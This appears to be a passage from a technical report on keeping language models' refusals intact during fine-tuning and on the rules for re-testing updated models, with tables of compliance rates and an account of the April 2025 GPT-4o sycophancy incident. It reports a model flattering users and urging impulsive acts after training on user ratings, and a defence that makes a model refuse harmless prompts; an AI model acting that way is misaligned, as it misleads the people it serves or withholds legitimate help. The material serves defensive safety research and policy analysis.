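A connectivity test is more useful for safety if the developer measures compliance with harmful requests as well as loss at each point, because this can show where refusals begin to fail. If compliance is 2% at $\alpha = 1$ but 30% at $\alpha = 1.1$, a little more training in the same direction could break the new model's refusals. Similarly, some of Soligo and colleagues' models became misaligned only when scaled up. The test also suits developers who plan to release a mixture, since a mixture can behave worse than both of its sources.

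A barrier in ordinary loss between a model and its fine-tuned version suggests that training replaced the model's old strategy instead of adjusting it, so untested behaviors may have changed as well. But fine-tuning can remove refusals without creating a barrier, so the model still needs safety tests even when the path is flat.

Even a flat compliance curve isn't a guarantee. The developer tests a limited number of points and could miss a narrow peak between them, and the path covers only one direction in weight space.

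The test also takes more work than the one it might replace. Running 500 harmful requests at 11 points produces 5,500 answers to grade, while testing the new model alone produces 500. Only those 500 answers show whether the new model still refuses these requests. The other 5,000 come from models that the developer may never release, and they cover no additional prompts.

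## Restricting updates during training to preserve safety

Researchers can test whether refusals depend on a quantity measured from the weights by limiting that quantity during fine-tuning. If refusals do depend on it, the limit should preserve them. Several proposed defenses work this way, so evaluating them also tests this dependence.

The experiments must also measure task performance, because a model that learns nothing keeps all its refusals. Preserved refusals count as evidence for a restriction only if the model learns the new task about as well as it would without the restriction. None of these defenses comes with a guarantee, unlike projection into a certified box.

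### Penalizing movement away from an alignment direction

AsFT is the training method that Yang and colleagues built on their narrow safety basin. It penalizes the part of the weight update perpendicular to the alignment direction (aligned weights minus base weights). If $C_\perp$ is the projection onto the perpendicular directions, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|C_\perp\,\Delta W\|^2 .$$

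For example, if the alignment direction is $(1, 0)$ and the update is $(3, 4)$, the penalty is $16\lambda$, and the movement of 3 along the alignment direction adds nothing to it.

Yang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four chat models on 900 news classification examples and 100 harmful ones.

| Model | Compliance, no penalty | Compliance, AsFT | Task accuracy, no penalty | Task accuracy, AsFT |
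|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.6% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6% | 15.2% | 90.3% | 92.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 49.2% | 5.2% | 90.3% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.0% | 6.0% | 88.3% | 86.6% |

With no harmful examples in the data, Llama-2's compliance was only 2.4% without the penalty and 1.6% with it, so the experiment mainly tests the penalty against harmful data.

Yang and colleagues' result is weak evidence that the alignment direction matters. Their method penalizes movement in every direction except that one. Because a weight matrix has millions of directions, this is almost the same as penalizing the total distance the weights move. As a control, they penalized movement along the alignment direction instead, and compliance stayed high. But that penalty leaves nearly every direction free, so it would probably have failed whichever direction they chose. A better control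 would penalize all movement perpendicular to a random direction.

A variant of AsFT that steers training away from directions found with harmful data is more informative because it restricts updates less. Across five dataset sizes, it lowered average compliance from 14.8% to 9.0% without reducing accuracy, while full AsFT lowered compliance to 3.2%.

A penalty on nearly all weight movement could also slow learning. When Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) applied AsFT to school mathematics in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Llama-2-7B-Chat's average compliance with direct requests and jailbreaks fell from 20.8% to 5.3%, but its mathematics accuracy also fell, from 41.2% to 19.7%. In Yang and colleagues' own mathematics test, accuracy had risen slightly, from 23.8% to 26.0%, so the effect on accuracy evidently depends on the training setup.

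### Projecting updates away from sensitive directions

Projection removes movement along chosen directions instead of penalizing it. Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors along the sensitive directions. Before each training step, the method replaces the gradient $g$ with

$$\tilde g = g - VV^\top g .$$

If the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the only sensitive direction is $(1, 0)$, the projected gradient is $(0, 4)$.

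*SafeAnchor* finds the sensitive directions from the Fisher matrix on 500 safety examples. Its main experiment fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, with 5,000 examples each. Its safety score averages refusal, truthfulness and freedom from bias, so it isn't a compliance rate. Ordinary LoRA ended with a safety score of 43.6 and a task score of 62.7. Strict projection raised the safety score to 79.6 but lowered the task score to 58.3. One would expect this drop in task score if, as Ponkshe and colleagues argue, safety has no weight directions of its own.

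A relaxed version, which restores part of the removed gradient in less sensitive layers, did better on both scores (82.4 and 60.8). Surprisingly, allowing more movement along the sensitive directions made the model safer, so the estimated directions may not be exactly the ones that matter.

The optimizer can also undo a projection. Suppose the sensitive direction is $(1, 2)$ and the projected gradient is $(2, -1)$, which is perpendicular to it. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its first step is proportional to $(1, -1)$, which is no longer perpendicular. To guarantee no movement along $V$, a developer has to project the final step instead of the gradient.

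Safe LoRA applies its projection after training. It compares each LoRA update with the difference between the aligned and base weights. If the two are too dissimilar, it projects the update onto a subspace built from that difference. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues tested it independently on four Llama and Qwen models and four harmless tasks in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). For each method, they picked the version with the highest task accuracy, as a practitioner would. Safe LoRA had a lower rate of harmful answers in 11 of 16 comparisons, but also lower accuracy in 11. For Qwen3-8B trained on science questions, harmful answers rose from 5.7% to 9.7%.

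They also found that some apparent safety failures were failures of coherence. After Qwen3-4B learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, it often gave similar answers to harmful requests, and the safety classifier flagged many of them as unsafe. Its measured rate of harmful answers was 48.7% with ordinary LoRA and 5.8% with Safe LoRA. Some of that improvement probably came from keeping the model able to write sentences.

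### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, combined a projection of the weights with a penalty on internal activations. For one matrix in each restricted layer, they collected the inputs $X$ that the matrix receives when the original model refuses harmful prompts. They then built a projection $\Pi$ onto the directions in which those inputs hardly vary, and replaced each update as follows:

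$$\Delta W \leftarrow \Delta W\,\Pi, \qquad \text{so that} \quad \Delta W\,\Pi X \approx 0 .$$

The matrix therefore gives almost the same outputs as before on those inputs. The second part uses a sparse autoencoder to find 100 features linked to refusal. If $z_b$ holds their current values on harmful prompt $b$ and $z_b^0$ their original values, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\|z_b - z_b^0\|^2 .$$

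Four models were fully fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples from one of three tasks: movie reviews, news classification or school mathematics. The table gives compliance rates averaged over the three tasks.

| Model | No restriction | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.3% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
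| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

These averages come from the published rates for each task. The paper's own average for Llama-2 with only the weights restricted is 17.8%, which doesn't match those rates.

The weight projection alone achieved most of the reduction. Adding the activation penalty lowered compliance by a further 2 to 7 points in three models but raised it by 4.6 points in Mistral, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that both constraints are necessary.

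The theoretical argument for combining them also has a gap. Peng, Zhang and colleagues point out that a layer's output can change even if its weights stay fixed, because its inputs can change. But for a fixed prompt, those inputs can change only if training alters weights in earlier layers. The argument therefore shows that restricting some of the weights is not enough, and their method restricts only the last matrix of the feed-forward block.

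Unrestricted layers can undermine the restriction by changing the input to the restricted matrix. Suppose a harmful prompt originally gives that matrix the input $(1, 0)$, and training adds $(0, 5)$ to one of its rows. The output stays the same, as intended. But if an earlier layer then shifts the input to $(1, 0.2)$, the update changes the output by 1.

Reported task accuracy averaged 84.4 to 87.7% with both constraints, compared with 82.8 to 85.0% with none. Restrictions can prevent overfitting, but the unrestricted runs may have had poor settings, so this difference also calls for caution. *RefusalGuard* (2026) penalizes only changes to internal states within a refusal subspace. On Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reduced compliance relative to ordinary LoRA more than the other methods tested.

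### Changing coordinates before freezing weights

Freezing individual weights can fail to preserve a behavior that depends on a combination of weights. Suppose a neuron has weights $(3, 1)$ and receives the input $(1, 1)$ on harmful requests, so it outputs 4. Freezing the first weight doesn't preserve this output, because training can still change the second. The output stays at 4 if training keeps the sum of the weights fixed, even if both weights change, for example to $(5, -1)$.

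Kim and colleagues apply this idea to whole matrices. They collect a layer's inputs on harmful requests with refusals and compute a matrix $U$ whose columns are the main directions of those inputs. They then rewrite the weights as $\widetilde W = WU$. Next, they mark the 10% of coefficients with the largest gradients on the refusals by setting $M = 1$, and train only the rest:

$$\widetilde W \leftarrow \widetilde W - \eta\,(1-M)\odot\nabla_{\widetilde W}\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}},$$

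where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Rewriting the weights doesn't change the function that the model computes.

The table compares this method with ordinary full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The Llama-3 models trained on a harder set than the others. Compliance is the average over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. A reply counts as compliant if it doesn't start with a known refusal phrase.

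| Model | Compliance, ordinary | Compliance, restricted | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.8% | 6.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 45.9% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.7% | 6.4% | 21.5% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3% | 5.6% | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% | 2.7% | 67.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4% | 5.0% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

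The gains are large for the two Llama-2 models and small for the others, which lost little safety in the first place.

The new coordinates help more with some starting models than others. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, applying the same freezing rule to the original weights lowered compliance to 9.2% with 40.4% accuracy, so most of the benefit came from choosing which weights to freeze. On a version of Llama-2-7B that Kim and colleagues had safety-trained, freezing 10% of the original weights left compliance at 34.0%, compared with 14.7% in the new coordinates.

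Protecting the wrong weights can be worse than protecting none. An older method that freezes "safety neurons" raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance from 9.3% to 54.4%.

### Restricting the weights or the answers

Continual learning studies how to train a model on new tasks without losing performance on old ones. Alssum and colleagues treated refusal as the old task. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data using several continual-learning methods.

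Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes weight distance, with each weight's movement scaled by its Fisher information $F_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2 .$$

Dark experience replay (DER) instead stores some safety prompts $x$ with the token scores $z$ that the safety-trained model gave. It penalizes changes in those scores:

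$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\,\|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2 .$$

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's last internal states close to their old values on the new task's data, so it needs no safety examples. At each step, A-GEM compares the task gradient with the gradient on stored safety examples and removes any part of the task gradient that conflicts. MagMax is the merging method described earlier. The table gives compliance rates, with task scores in parentheses.

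| Method | School mathematics | Movie reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% (24.8) | 6.2% (95.4) | 46.4% (20.7) |
| EWC | 44.8% (23.8) | 1.6% (92.2) | 8.7% (8.5) |
| MagMax | 16.0% (22.8) | 2.2% (90.4) | 9.3% (14.6) |
| LwF | 2.7% (20.4) | 2.1% (94.5) | 4.3% (18.9) |
| A-GEM | 0.9% (22.6) | 1.6% (95.4) | 0.4% (20.7) |
| DER | 0.5% (22.0) | 0.7% (94.4) | 0.5% (18.9) |

EWC is the most direct test here of whether limiting a weight distance preserves refusals, and it did poorly. On mathematics it left compliance at 44.8%, and on code it reduced the task score by more than half. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that a Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting much less well than output divergence did. But EWC ignores interactions between weights, so a Fisher penalty that includes them might work better.

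DER also kept compliance low when the mathematics data included harmful examples, with rates rising only to 2.3% with 10% harmful data and 4.8% with 30%. A-GEM's compliance rose to 16.6% with 10%. LwF's reported compliance stayed at 2.7% with 10% harmful data but rose to 55.6% with 20%. LwF's reported rates at 10% are identical to its rates on harmless data for all three tasks, so the 10% figures may be a reporting error.

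Some of DER's safety came from making the model refuse more prompts in general. After training on mathematics with 10% harmful data, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% for LwF.

### Erosion over successive updates

Small safety losses can add up when a developer updates the same model repeatedly. An extension of the *SafeAnchor* experiment added updates on finance and science after those on medicine, law and code, and recorded the composite safety score after each update.

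| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

The first three ordinary updates together caused a drop of 47.8 points, 3.6 times the drop from the first alone. A developer who compared each model only with its immediate predecessor would never see a drop of more than 18 points. The order of the first three subjects made little difference.

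Besides projecting gradients, the full method penalizes changes in the model's answers to safety prompts, tests refusals after each update, and briefly retrains the model on safety examples if too many refusals fail. Even with these additions, the safety score still fell by about 2 points per update, which could add up to a large drop over dozens of updates.

### Whether a fixed subspace goes out of date

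Most of these methods choose which directions to protect before training starts. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), which introduced the alignment instability condition, argues that projection therefore protects refusals only temporarily, because the curvature behind the paper's quartic law bends the training path back into sensitive directions.

That argument doesn't apply directly to a method that projects every step. If each step has no component along the protected directions, the weights never move along them, even if the path curves. But the model's behavior can become sensitive to other directions. Suppose a refusal score is $a - b^2/2$ and both weights start at zero. Only $a$ has a first-order effect on the score there, so a fixed projection freezes $a$ and leaves $b$ free. Raising $b$ to 2 then lowers the score by 2.

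Experiments suggest that recomputing the subspace helps somewhat. In the three-subject version of the SafeAnchor experiment, the final safety score was 85.2 when the subspace was recomputed after each subject, 80.1 when it wasn't, and 43.6 with ordinary LoRA. This comparison can't show how quickly a subspace goes out of date within one training run, because the method recomputes it only between runs.

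Fixed restrictions preserve safety less well at higher learning rates. When Peng, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.0001, compliance rose from 35% to 68% under their combined method and from 47% to 82% under AsFT. Larger steps could make a fixed subspace go out of date sooner, but they also move the unrestricted weights further, and this result doesn't separate the two explanations.

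Constant updating isn't enough either. A-GEM uses a fresh safety gradient at every step, yet it lost much of its protection when the data contained harmful examples. Updating is also risky because a subspace computed after refusals have weakened may describe the damaged behavior. SafeAnchor reduces this risk by merging the old and new directions, but each merge can leave fewer directions for learning. A clearer test of updating would compare one long fine-tune using a fixed subspace with another using a regularly updated one, without retraining either on safety examples.

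### Training for robustness to noise and rounding

Liu and colleagues tried to make refusals robust before anyone changes the weights. They first gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then a short refinement with *zeroth-order* optimization, which estimates a gradient without calculating derivatives. Each step adds a small random vector to the weights, subtracts the same vector from the original weights, and compares the safety loss $f$ at the two points:

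$$\hat g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v .$$

The weights then move along $-\hat g$. Over many random vectors $v$, these steps lower the average loss at points around the weights, so they should favor weights that tolerate noise. The refinement changes only the layers where noise and rounding raise the safety loss most. The table gives compliance rates from the HarmBench classifier.

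| Change to the model | Original | After safety training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Activation noise, level 0.08 | 20.3% | 15.3% | 13.7% |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement. Refinement lowered compliance by a further 1 to 2 points in three of the four altered versions, but the results varied with the grader. Measured by refusal phrases, compliance fell from 13.7% to 10.0% for 4-bit weights but rose from 14.7% to 15.6% for weight noise.

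The refinement took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the safety training, and used about a third as much memory. In a separate comparison, ten zeroth-order steps also gave lower average compliance than ten additional ordinary steps, so the benefit didn't come only from longer training. Liu and colleagues didn't fine-tune the refined models on new tasks, and safeguards tested against one kind of change have failed against others.

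## Updates to deployed models and the rules for re-testing

Developers of widely used chatbots keep changing their models after release, and many never publish the weights. Outsiders can see that the answers have changed but can't measure how much the weights did. Regulators and developers must still decide which updates need new tests or create new legal duties. They mostly base this on the computing power an update used, the product's declared purpose or the model's measured abilities, rather than on how the weights changed.

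### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The most detailed account of what followed is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the behavior was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

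For each major update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested many small training adjustments separately and then combined them in one model. The April adjustments included better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One added a reward signal to reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, each adjustment had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In a shorter account published three days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

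Two adjustments that are harmless alone can combine badly. In a hypothetical case, the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the candid answer earns $0.8 - 0.4w$ and the flattering one $0.5 + 0.4w$, so the flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.375. Two adjustments that each raise $w$ from 0.2 to 0.3 both pass when tested alone, but together they raise it to 0.4, and training favors flattery.

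### What the tests missed

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, ran safety tests, and had experienced staff talk to the model. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the new model with the old one among a small number of users. The April update generally did well on the automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to score well.

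OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its researchers were already studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Tests of hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it because the results with users were good, and later called that decision wrong.

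OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle", but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to describe the known limitations of incremental ones.

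### Would the weights have given warning?

OpenAI's two accounts don't give a weight distance or a curvature for the update, and outsiders can't calculate either without both sets of weights. The incident is therefore not evidence for or against such measures, and neither is any other incident in a model whose weights stay private.

OpenAI could calculate the distance between a model's weights before and after an update, but that number would mean little without the same measurement for updates that went well. By its own count, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If one of five updates is bad, a score unrelated to behavior still has a one-in-five chance of ranking it highest.

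Another problem with a curvature measure is that someone has to choose the behavior whose sensitive directions it describes. A developer who estimated the Fisher matrix on refusals of harmful requests could have missed a change in how the model responds to an angry or anxious user. OpenAI would have had to think of sycophancy before choosing suitable prompts, and it could then have tested for it directly.

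### Compute as the trigger

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Someone else who fine-tunes the model can also become a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on July 18, 2025, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

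| Situation | Compute threshold |
|---|---|
| Model counts as general-purpose, if it generates language or turns text into images or video | $10^{23}$ FLOP |
| Law presumes the model is among the most capable, with systemic risk | $10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Modifier becomes a provider | One third of the original training compute |
| Same, if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute | About $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ for others |

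A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document the modification and its training data, not the whole model. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

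The $10^{23}$ figure was still current at the end of July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). There is more pressure to change the $10^{25}$ figure. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

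For ordinary fine-tuning, the one-third rule is really a limit on the amount of training text. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to run the model and four to compute the gradients. If the original model has $N$ weights and its developer trained it on $D$ tokens, a modifier who trains the same model on $D'$ tokens uses

$$\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{6ND'}{6ND} = \frac{D'}{D}$$

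of the original compute. The size of the model cancels out, which is one reason the Commission chose a relative threshold. The content of the text doesn't enter the formula, so 5,000 recipes and 5,000 harmful answers of the same length count equally.

Compute isn't a good stand-in for weight distance either. Reinforcement learning can take more compute than supervised fine-tuning, because the model must generate the answers it learns from. But reinforcement learning had moved the weights far less in the checkpoints Shiromani measured.

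### A short LoRA run

Suppose a company takes a model with 8 billion weights that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about $6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so the threshold for a modification is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The company then fine-tunes the model with LoRA for one pass over 5,000 everyday instructions of 400 tokens each, or 2 million tokens. This takes at most about $6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (2 \times 10^6) = 9.6 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. LoRA uses somewhat less because it computes no gradients for the frozen weights.

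The run is 2.5 million times too small to meet the threshold, which would require training on 5 trillion tokens, or 12.5 billion such examples. It is also about 350,000 times too small to meet the fallback threshold of $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. But in Cao and colleagues' experiments, LoRA runs on similar everyday instructions weakened refusals.

This is consistent with the Commission's aim of identifying modifications so large that they use a lot of new data and change the model in ways its original provider couldn't reasonably foresee. The Commission deliberately left out small modifiers and acknowledged that few modifications might currently qualify. A company below the threshold has no new duties as a model provider, but its customers can't tell from this whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

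The rule also leaves unclear whether a modification below the threshold can make the modifier a provider. The guidelines call the threshold indicative, and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. One could therefore argue that a training run that uses little compute but removes the refusals from a very capable model meets the test, because it changes the model's systemic risk. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats crossing the threshold as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider.

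The one-third rule doesn't apply to a developer's own updates. Under the guidelines, anything a provider does to its model after the start of pretraining, including quantization and merging, is part of the same model's lifecycle. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. An update like the one to GPT-4o would fall under this duty today if the model had systemic risk, however little compute the update used.

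### Declared purpose as the trigger

The AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company whose modification results in a high-risk system may become that system's provider. For uses like recruitment, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

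This trigger can apply without any weight update. If a company starts selling an unchanged chat model as a tool for ranking applicants, the system becomes high-risk. According to Mayer Brown, draft guidelines from May 2026 also cover providers who describe a system as broadly useful and don't exclude high-risk uses. The LoRA run in the example would matter under these rules if it were meant to build a recruitment tool, but not because it weakened refusals.

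The rules for high-risk uses apply from December 2, 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Systems already in service by then are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices declare changes in advance. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a device's AI software, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorized the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new marketing application. Other changes can still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

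For example, a plan for software that finds fractures in X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each new version still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. The plan would not cover retraining the software to find tumors. The manufacturer would have to test each new version, but would not need to file a new application if the change is within the plan. A certified region could add evidence to such a plan, but only for the property and data that the certificate covers.

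The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version on August 18, 2025. Its recommendations are not legally enforceable. Tests are also easier to specify for the narrow devices it covers, such as a fracture detector, which has one task and a known right answer for each test image. A general chatbot has neither, and OpenAI's tests in April 2025 did not include one for the behavior that went wrong.

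### Measured capability as the trigger

Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk is organized around what a model can do. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, include:

- significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
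- having enough autonomy and access to sensitive assets that sabotage could plausibly make a later catastrophe more likely
- automating AI research, either by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost or by doubling the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic's rules on when to repeat its assessments have changed several times. It originally evaluated its models every three months. After finishing one round three days late, it extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed tests. Version 3.0, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, which assess risk across all of its deployed models. According to a third-party summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how it changes the risks. Version 3.3, which took effect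 on May 26, revised how Anthropic handles such updates between reports (Anthropic, 2026).

A re-testing rule triggered by capability gains can miss an update that removes a model's refusals. If a model can already help with a biological weapon but refuses to, removing the refusal makes it more dangerous without making it more capable. Anthropic doesn't rely on refusals alone for this risk. It also uses classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, and a weight update to the main model leaves them unchanged. The Risk Reports also cover how the models tend to behave, even if a change in behavior doesn't trigger a new assessment.

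The triggers can be compared by asking whether a developer's own personality update, like the one to GPT-4o, would set them off today.

| Rule | Trigger | Effective or issued | Set off by a personality update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | Compute | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | No, it covers only other companies' modifications |
| EU high-risk rules | Declared purpose | December 2027 and August 2028 | Only if the purpose or design also changes |
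| FDA change control plan | Change outside the declared plan | August 2025 | No, it covers only medical devices |
| Anthropic's updates between Risk Reports | Measured capability | February 2026, revised May 2026 | Not unless capability also rises |
| OpenAI's launch rules | Any launch | May 2025 | Yes |

OpenAI's rule covers the widest range of updates because it doesn't require anyone to predict which ones are small enough to skip testing. It still depends on OpenAI choosing the right behaviors to test and acting on the results, and in April 2025 OpenAI launched an update despite its testers' doubts.
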